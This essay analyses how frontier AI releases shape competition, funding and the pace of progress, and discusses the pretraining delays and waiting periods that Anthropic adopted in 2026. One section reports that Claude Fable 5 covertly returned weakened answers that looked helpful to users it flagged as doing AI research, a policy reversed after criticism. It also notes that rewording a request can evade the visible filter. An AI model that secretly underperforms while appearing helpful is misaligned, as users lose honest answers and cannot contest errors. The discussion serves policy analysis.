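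Later events offer little evidence that Claude 3 hurried OpenAI's next major model, as some had feared it would. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, 17 months after Claude 3. OpenAI released its first reasoning model six months after Claude 3, but signs of that work were already visible in 2023. Claude 3 may still have influenced OpenAI's smaller releases or how it assigned staff, which outsiders can't easily see.

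DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was a stronger test because it showed rivals that they had a close competitor and also gave them weights and methods they could use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company would bring some releases forward. OpenAI launched o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, 11 days after R1, but had already announced it in December. The launch date is therefore weak evidence that R1 made OpenAI move faster.

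Capability scores do not show whether R1 spurred the American laboratories to work harder. The American lead over China widened in the months after R1's release, which would fit that explanation. But progress at the frontier had already sped up with OpenAI's first reasoning models, so those laboratories may have just continued with a method they had discovered before R1.

In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" of his own after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. Qi reports that OpenAI moved resources from planned products to speed up its response. This is good evidence that a rival's success changed OpenAI's priorities, but weaker evidence of faster progress at the frontier, because staff who stop work on one product may only be improving another. Qi's brief account also does not show that OpenAI cut its safety testing.

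### Why the effect is hard to measure

To measure the effect of a release, researchers need to know what rivals would have done without it, which outsiders can't tell from launch dates alone. Suppose a rival launches a model four weeks after a competitor's release. If it had always planned to launch then, the release changed nothing. If it had planned to launch six weeks later, it moved the date forward, but it may have saved all six weeks by cutting testing from eight weeks to two, with no faster research.

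Laboratories also receive new chips at similar times, read the same papers and hire from one another, so they may release models close together even if none of them is reacting to a rival. Company statements are an imperfect guide to why they act, because executives want to seem responsible to the public and competitive to investors. The effect of restraint is even harder to assess, because nobody can observe the race that Anthropic might have started by releasing a model in the summer of 2022.

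A rival's quick move after a release can be hard to interpret. Soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI expanded a programme that gave selected users access to its cybersecurity tools. But the programme had been running since February, and Ding points out that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. The expansion may also have been meant to help defenders rather than to catch up. Ding recommends comparing a rival's actions with the schedules it had already set for computing and launches, but companies rarely publish these.

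In the clearest documented case of a laboratory starting new research in response to a rival, the laboratory was responding to rumours rather than a release. OpenAI reported that it began targeted work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A laboratory that withholds a model to avoid provoking its rivals may therefore still provoke them if news of its progress gets out.

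## How releases pay for the next model

Releasing a model affects how much its developer can spend on the next one. Customers pay to use the released model, and investors put in more money when sales are strong. The developer spends the revenue and the investment on chips and staff. A developer that keeps its best model private earns nothing from it directly and has to persuade investors without sales figures for it.

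### Revenue, losses and research spending

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports sales of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's spending on computing power rose from $2.3 billion to $8.9 billion over the same period, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). Most of that went on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Research computing therefore cost at least $4.5 billion, or more than a quarter of revenue. Not all of this spending made the next model more capable, because research also includes failed experiments and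 safety work.

The company's net loss of $80.7 billion is misleading because $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that investors can convert into shares. The operating loss was $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

The table shows each company's profit or loss, excluding the cost of paying staff in shares.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating margin |
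|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first | $4.7 billion | −13% |
| Anthropic, second | $11.6 billion | +19% |
| Anthropic, third | $16.8 billion | +11% |
| OpenAI, second | $6.7 billion | −150% |
| OpenAI, third | $10.0 billion | −109% |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of all sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

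OpenAI depends much more on investors. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. Its costs were therefore about

10.0 + 10.9 = $20.9 billion,

of which customers paid 48%. That excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

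Sales depend on how a model compares with its rivals. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes OpenAI's recovery to demand for its newer models and business products. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% to about 45% over the same months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with competitors' models. A company that holds back its best model while others sell theirs can expect a similar slowdown.

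### How quickly the money matters

Revenue from a release takes longer to affect progress than distillation does, because companies order computing power years ahead. Anthropic has committed to spend $542 billion to $567 billion on future computing and infrastructure, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Some of the contracts last 20 years, and some don't begin until 2028 or later. Mowshowitz gives a total of about $800 billion, which may also include deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion and data-centre leases worth $125.2 billion. Adding these to Forlini's range gives $788 billion to $813 billion.

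Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so even $542 billion is about eight years of revenue. The company can meet these commitments only if its sales keep growing or investors keep funding it. Because it has ordered the chips, it has a strong reason to release models that customers will pay for.

A company with as much cash as Anthropic could hold a model back for several months without cutting its next training run, though a smaller laboratory might not survive the delay. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for more than five years of computing at its second-quarter rate of $5.6 billion per quarter. The share sale raised another $81 billion, the largest amount on record, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

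Money also speeds up frontier progress only if it buys computing power that would otherwise not exist or would be put to less useful work. When chip factories are at full capacity, a laboratory with more money may just outbid another one. Part of Anthropic's spending goes to its rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft build their own models, but they also supply Anthropic with computing power, own stakes in it and sell Claude through their cloud marketplaces. A successful Claude release therefore helps pay for Google's data centres as well as Anthropic's research.

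### Why alignment sells

Customers pay in large part for alignment in the commercial sense, meaning that the model does what they ask. A base model only continues text, so when OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a list of similar requests, such as explaining gravity to a six-year-old. People could get useful work out of GPT-3 with carefully written prompts, but most customers don't want to learn to write them.

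*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps.

1. The contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The model wrote several answers to each prompt and the contractors ranked them. A separate reward model learned to give each answer a score, r, that predicted the rankings.
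3. Reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced by the first step.

The reward model treats the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point more, it is 73%.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. The reinforcement learning step for the larger InstructGPT model took less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining.

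The raters judged how well the small model handled the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers made. It had no new source of broad knowledge, so it wasn't necessarily more capable in every way. But customers were paying OpenAI for help with those requests, and the company soon made InstructGPT their default model.

Some safety gains came with the commercial ones. In tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3. But it also followed bad instructions better, and its answers were more toxic than GPT-3's when users explicitly asked for toxic text. A high rating also doesn't show that a model has no conflicting aims of its own, since raters see only the answers.

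### Did human feedback speed up AI?

Researchers who wanted to make advanced AI safe, including Paul Christiano at OpenAI, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT. After ChatGPT's success, some people in AI safety argued that this research had done harm by making AI profitable sooner.

Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that RLHF research had only a small effect on the pace of progress. He thought RLHF was not yet very important to companies' income, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and developers could fix obvious faults in other ways. The method would matter more as models improved, but by then companies would have had ample reason to develop it themselves. He also expected safety researchers to contribute only a small part of total progress, since they were few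 and were not trying to speed it up.

Christiano added that a delay would be partly offset later. If models seemed less useful than they could be, companies would spend less for a while, then increase spending abruptly once they discovered what the models could do. He preferred a more gradual rise, partly because he expected most useful safety work to happen on systems closer to being dangerous.

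Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that ChatGPT had just become a huge success and that RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. ChatGPT's launch had also set off a rush of investment. Christiano answered that other changes mattered more. ChatGPT was a conversational assistant that anyone could try, whereas OpenAI had offered GPT-3 mainly to programmers, and most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

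The InstructGPT results partly support each of them. Raters preferred the models trained with reinforcement learning to those trained only on written examples, so RLHF improved the product, but imitation alone had already made a large difference. Christiano is probably right that ChatGPT could have succeeded without RLHF, though that does little to show that alignment was commercially unimportant. Training a model to imitate helpful conversations is also alignment training in the commercial sense, and ChatGPT would have been a much worse product with neither method.

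Companies wanted models that followed instructions, so they would probably have found a way to train them even without safety researchers. Those researchers may have brought the first popular chatbot forward by some months, but nobody has a good way to measure this. Christiano's argument about delay is also uncertain. Companies can raise spending quickly, but new chip factories and data centres take years to build, so part of a delay could last.

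### What a second strong competitor does to funding

A good model from a second company may attract new money to the industry or divide the money already there. The forum post *Anthropic AI made the right call* argues that the release of Claude 3 Opus in 2024 divided the money. If OpenAI alone had the best version of a world-changing technology, it could charge high prices, and investors would pay a lot for a share of the profits. Once Anthropic had a comparable model, neither company could charge as much, and investors could no longer tell which would win. The post compares a world in which OpenAI receives X billion dollars with one in which OpenAI and Anthropic receive X/3 each.

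In the post's example, the two companies together receive a third less than OpenAI would have received alone. But a second company can bring in investors who missed the first one or want to spread their risk. Suppose a monopolist would raise $90 billion, while two competitors would raise $60 billion each. Total funding rises to $120 billion, but the largest single budget falls by a third. Competition then delays an advance that needs one $80 billion training run, but it may well speed up one that needs a new idea, because the two laboratories can try different approaches.

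Bell Labs is the best-known example of what concentrated funding can do. Its parent company, AT&T, had a near-monopoly on American telephone service, and the income supported decades of research that produced the transistor, information theory and the Unix operating system. Breaking up AT&T earlier might have slowed that work, so competition does not always speed up technology. The comparison with AI developers is imperfect, though, because AT&T was regulated and had little fear of losing customers, so it could wait a long time for results. A 1956 antitrust settlement also required it to license its existing patents to most companies for free, and much of the later progress in transistors happened elsewhere.

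So far, investors don't seem to have been dividing a fixed sum among AI companies. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, before its public share sale. The following month OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Nobody knows how much OpenAI would have raised without a strong competitor, but the post's prediction that investment would shrink looks wrong.

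Its point about prices has held up better. The Straits Times lists "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery. Lower prices can leave less for research even when sales rise. Suppose a company charges $10 for work that costs it $6 in computing, which leaves $4. If it cuts the price to $8, it keeps only $2 and has to sell twice as much to fund the same amount of research. Doing twice the work also takes twice as many chips, some of which might otherwise have trained the next model.

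### Price pressure from open weights

Open weights can lower prices further, because any company with the hardware can offer the same model. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites two studies that found open models priced 70% to 90% below closed models of similar ability.

Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, shows how this could affect a leader's income even though the model is well behind. The Rundown AI (2026), in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Suppose Opus costs $1 a task and a customer can check automatically whether an answer works. The customer could try Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus, at an average cost of

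0.10 + 0.35 × 1 = $0.45 a task.

Anthropic would then receive 35 cents a task instead of a dollar. It would lose much less on work where mistakes are expensive or hard to detect, since customers would have more reason to pay for the better model from the start.

Amazon can afford this better than a company that depends on selling models. It rents out computing power, so it can profit when customers run more AI, whichever model they choose. It also owns part of Anthropic, which gives it some reason not to push prices too low.

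### How markets react to open and closed releases

If investors expect open models to reduce profits, share prices should reflect it. In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, the chip maker Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value in one day as investors questioned how much companies would keep spending on AI. One case may not be typical, so Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, examined 23 open-weight and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025.

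The study mainly tracks bond yields, the annual returns that investors receive, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Many releases were close together, so the calculation separates their overlapping effects. It also adjusts for the general trend in yields. An earlier study by Andrews and Farboodi, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), found that long-term yields fell around the release of AI models, most of which were closed.

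| Type of release | Change in the yield on 30-year US government bonds |
|---|---|
| Closed | Down 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points |
| Open-weight | Up 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points |
| Both together | No clear change |

The difference between open and closed releases was statistically significant, and the fall after closed releases was clearer than the rise after open ones. Corporate bonds showed a similar pattern. Neither a model's performance nor its distance from the frontier explained the difference, and Chinese open models had about the same effect as other open models.

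The reason is unclear. Open models may lead many more companies to borrow and invest, which would raise yields. Investors may also expect open and closed releases to have different effects on economic growth or on the risk of disaster. The dates may also have coincided with other economic news, a real possibility with only 47 releases. American technology companies' share prices seemed to do worse around open releases than closed ones in 2023 and 2024, but the estimates were too imprecise to rely on.

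Even if releases caused the whole change in yields, the effect on AI funding would be modest. A company that borrowed $100 billion at a rate 0.15 percentage points higher would pay an extra $150 million a year, less than 1% of what Anthropic now spends on computing. Lost sales or a fall in share prices could reduce funding far more.

### Anthropic's share price after the delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed up 15.86% (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound*). The company's value rose by $190 billion to $1.42 trillion (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*).

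Other factors besides the announcement may have contributed to the rise. 정 reports the view that the safety measures increased trust in the company, but also mentions bargain hunting, since the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained more than 7% without announcing any delay.

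Anthropic's shares had also jumped on the previous trading day, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) records.

| Trading day | Anthropic | Nasdaq Composite index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 27 November | +10.98% | +2.31% | 8.7 points |
| Monday 30 November | +15.86% | +1.45% | 14.4 points |

Anthropic's shares had therefore beaten the market by almost nine points the day before the company announced anything. As of Monday, they had traded for only seven days, too few to establish how much they normally move.

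The rise in the share price is still decent evidence that investors don't always punish caution. If they had considered a six-week delay a serious loss, the shares would probably not have gained so much, whatever else happened that day. But investors may have welcomed a short delay because they expected it to prevent an expensive accident, or because Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during it. They might react very differently to a year's delay, or to Anthropic withholding a finished model while OpenAI sold an equal one.

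Anthropic already had the money from its share sale, so Monday's price did not change what it could spend that week. A lasting fall would make it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in shares, but shareholders could not easily force the company to release a model. Under the arrangements in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder decisions, and the directors have a legal duty to balance investors' profits against Anthropic's stated public purpose.

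## Using the strongest model to build the next one

A laboratory that withholds a model gives up the sales, but its own staff can still use it to write training code, run experiments, grade training data and look for ways to improve the next model. Withholding a model therefore doesn't necessarily slow its developer down. It may even speed up the developer's research for a while, because chips that would have served customers are free for that work.

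Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes it as a range of activities. At one end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters data or to speed up the calculations on their chips. At the other, a future model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei believes AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

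### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

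METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

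The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Faster progress could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain it, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. Its tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and without it the pace would be about 1.2. Anthropic would then be progressing

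2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times

as fast as it would without AI's help.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold details that rivals could use to speed up their own work. That is a plausible reason, since know-how does spread, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares the findings with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company must recognise a "dramatic acceleration" when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic already has.

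Progress on well-specified tasks may exaggerate how much a model helps with real research, where people often disagree about what a good answer is. When Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, it estimated that human researchers would agree with the benchmark's preferred choices only 77% of the time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that forecasts extrapolated from benchmark scores overestimated the length of task that models could complete with 80% reliability, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI's internal work and 41 for Google's.

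### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has released a different kind of evidence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well the company's base models predict text. If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is

−log p.

A model that gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11. The model's average loss over a long text is its log-perplexity, and lower is better.

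Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested all of them on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, this means perplexity had been falling by 2% a year and is now falling by 14%.

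The sharp fall in loss could be mostly OpenAI catching up, although the timing would also fit a large contribution from AI. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied those improvements together, using computing power it had built up in the meantime.

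The measure also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. OpenAI's record is good evidence that its pretraining improved quickly in 2026 but poor evidence of why. METR's assessment is more useful for identifying the cause, because its staff could ask the researchers and see how they used AI.

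Neither analysis measures the advantage of keeping a model private. METR compares Anthropic with its own past, when it had much weaker models or made less use of them. A rival that can buy a good model today also gets help with its research, so the advantage of a private model is only the difference between it and the best model rivals can use.

### Why the gap with outsiders may grow

That difference could grow if progress speeds up. Suppose a developer always releases its models three months after its staff start using them. At the recent frontier rate of 14 index points a year, outsiders are 3.5 points behind the staff. If that rate doubles, the same delay puts them 7 points behind.

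The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also expects the delay to grow. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) lists the work that a public release requires, including safeguards, legal review, arrangements with cloud companies and training for tasks such as slide design that do little for AI research. A company racing to improve its models has an incentive to skip this work. It may also fear that each stronger release will provoke a public or government reaction, particularly once models start to replace office workers.

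But companies also have a reason to sell access to their strongest model, because they need revenue from customers to pay for the computing power they have ordered. Patel's prediction is more plausible for a company that already has a lot of cash, or one whose investors care more about who eventually wins than about next year's revenue.

### Claude Fable 5's limits on AI development

A developer can also release a model but restrict its use for AI research. Anthropic tried this with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Fable would give less effective help to people building frontier language models. The restriction covered work such as designing AI chips, building pretraining software, and spreading training across many machines.

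*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reasons. Recent models had become able to accelerate their own development. Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but written terms mainly restrain customers who choose to follow them. Enforcing the terms through the model would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

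Users were told when Fable's safeguards for biology and cybersecurity had been triggered, but not when the new one had. If Anthropic's system detected a restricted request, it could alter the wording before it reached the model, shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or use a version of the model with a small amount of extra training. The user would still get an answer that looked helpful, but it would be less useful.

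The company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, or three requests in every 10,000, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. These figures suggest that the safeguard would affect few customers but could affect those few a great deal. If exactly 0.1% of organisations were involved and they sent an average number of requests, the affected share of their own traffic would be

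0.03 ÷ 0.1 = 30%.

The share would be lower if they were heavy users, as AI developers probably are.

Most of the criticism concerned the secrecy. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had deliberately weakened it, and might drop a good idea because Fable's weakened version of it didn't work. A customer flagged by mistake would not know to complain. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the frustrating but visible filters, but called the hidden limits the damaging part of Anthropic's safety story. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* accused the company of a double standard for training its models on the open internet while forbidding others to train on Claude's outputs.

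Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using Fable to develop frontier models, whether its motive was safety, competition or both. But he called the hidden version of this restriction a serious mistake.

Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours. It announced that flagged requests would visibly switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8, as requests flagged by the other safeguards did. It revised its system card on 11 June, a day before American export controls took Fable off the market. According to the card's list of changes, the limits on AI development were no longer different in kind from Fable's other safeguards.

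The visible switch is much fairer to customers, who can now use another tool or dispute a mistake. It also makes evasion easier, because a rival can reword a request until it no longer triggers the switch. Even with a perfect filter, rivals could still get help from Opus 4.8, their own models or another company's. Fable's limits could therefore slow a rival only to the extent that Fable is more useful than the rival's best alternative, and nobody has published an estimate of that difference.

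Laboratories value one another's tools. In August 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI's staff were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5, according to *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*. The post proposes requiring a laboratory that uses a model internally to offer it to researchers at other laboratories too, which is the reverse of the Fable policy.

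### Jeremy Howard's opposite proposal

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued that Anthropic had restricted the wrong side and that its policy did not fit its stated concerns. In a thread quoted by Willison, he proposed that a leading laboratory that wants to slow AI down should keep its best model out of its own frontier research and let everybody else use it. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition" and that this would also prevent a dangerous concentration of power. Howard himself doesn't want to slow AI's self-improvement and would prefer to open it to as many people as possible.

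In an invented example, a leader stands at 150 points and a follower at 144, and each gains one point a month using older models. The leader then finishes a model that makes research 20% faster. The table compares where the two would be a year later under each policy, if nothing else changed.

| Who uses the new model for AI research | Leader | Follower | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 162.0 | 156.0 | 6 months |
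| Only the leader (Anthropic's policy) | 164.4 | 156.0 | 7 months |
| Only the follower (Howard's proposal) | 162.0 | 158.4 | 3.6 months |
| Both | 164.4 | 158.4 | 5 months |

Anthropic's policy keeps followers further behind but does not slow the frontier, because the leader reaches 164.4 whether or not the follower can use the model. Howard's proposal would slow the frontier more, as he says, but would not stop it, as he also claims. The leader's researchers would still have their older models and their own ideas, so they would gain 12 points instead of 14.4.

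The proposal also works less well when a rival is close behind. A rival one point behind would gain 0.2 points a month on the leader and overtake it after five months. If the restriction applied only to the original leader, the rival could advance the frontier at the faster rate. If it applied to whichever laboratory was ahead, the new leader could use the second-best model instead, which would be almost as good. Howard's rule would therefore slow the frontier most when one laboratory has a long lead, which is also when the concentration of power is most worrying.

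A shorter lag has its own dangers, since in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a smaller advantage takes more risks to stay ahead. Anthropic's policy protects the leader's advantage, but the leader has to choose to use the extra time on safety rather than on getting further ahead. Amodei acknowledges part of the problem, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

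### Anthropic delays its next training run

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, denied that an incident had prompted the decision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring, fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and would extend the delay if it was still dissatisfied in January.

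*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway, which outsiders cannot rule out. Another noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a sacrifice even if the delay is not.

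The effect on capabilities is probably small. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the group's model, the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% of its length.

The main reason is the assumption that Anthropic continues its research and development. Its staff can test new methods, improve reinforcement learning and run experiments with existing models, then use what they learn in the postponed run. If the company had stopped this work too, the estimate would be much too low. Lifland already thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

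The delay could improve safety even if it slows the frontier by only two or three days, because six weeks of security work could prevent a theft of the weights. It is therefore more useful for letting safety work catch up than for slowing the frontier.

### The 14-day wait

For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is an experiment, and the company may lengthen it. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic's separate pause on general releases of frontier models does not by itself stop its researchers from using them.

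A 14-day wait doesn't cost 14 days of progress, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research 20% faster than the old one. In 14 days, the researchers would have done 14 × 1.2 = 16.8 days' work, measured at the old pace, but without the new model they do only 14. Once they can use it, they need

2.8 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 2.3 days

to make up the difference. In general, if W is the length of the wait and s is the speed of research with the new model divided by the speed with the old one,

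delay = W × (1 − 1/s).

| Research is faster with the new model by | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 days | 2.9 days | 4.3 days |
| 20% | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The wait delays research the most when a new model is much better than the last one, which is also when a developer most needs time to test it. The delays add up over successive models. Six models, each 20% better for research than the one before, would bring the total delay to 14 days.

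Forecasts that follow many generations of models give larger totals. Lifland projects that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic sustained it, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's forecasting model up to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They projected a delay of 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day wait.

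All these forecasts come from versions of one forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that they are highly uncertain. His figures for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, which he calls generous.

Critics think a 14-day wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Even if Anthropic stopped all research during each wait, six waits would add up to only 84 days. The AI Futures Project likes the idea of waiting periods but wants longer ones. It also wants limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which would restrict the work that continues during a wait.

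A company could also weaken a waiting period by starting it early. Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and a developer might begin the waiting period with an early checkpoint, then use a much better one as soon as the period ended. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that developers send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint and use that exact version only for safety testing until the required number of days has passed. Training could continue in the meantime, because a rule that stopped it would encourage companies to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

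Patel would add a condition to Amodei's proposal that a company could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. If a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to let customers use a model, Patel argues, it shouldn't trust the model to design the next one either. Under this rule, withholding a model would slow its developer for as long as the model stayed private, because the company's researchers would have to keep using older models.

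This rule would close much of the gap between staff and customers, but it would also give rivals more to learn from. Patel suggests that public versions could refuse to help with frontier AI research, as Fable did. That would limit direct help, though rivals could still train on the model's other answers. The rule would probably slow progress at the frontier and shorten followers' lag. It would have to apply to every leading company, because a laboratory that adopted it alone would give competitors access to its best model at least 90 days before its own researchers could use it to build the next one.

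## Who is delayed when access is restricted

Patel's rule would slow a developer's own researchers. More often, a developer or a government restricts a model to slow others, such as hackers, hostile states or competitors. Whether that works depends on what these groups can use instead. In Commey's mathematical analysis, withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get a similar capability, and they may not be the people the developer is worried about.

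### Who can find a substitute

Commey imagines a laboratory that has already trained a model useful for both attack and defence, such as one that finds software flaws. Three groups might use it.

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model's weights, distil it, buy access through resellers or use a similar foreign model.
- Opportunistic attackers have little money or skill and mostly use whatever is easy to get.
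- Defenders are the many people and organisations that maintain and protect software. Those with small budgets often lack the adversaries' routes.

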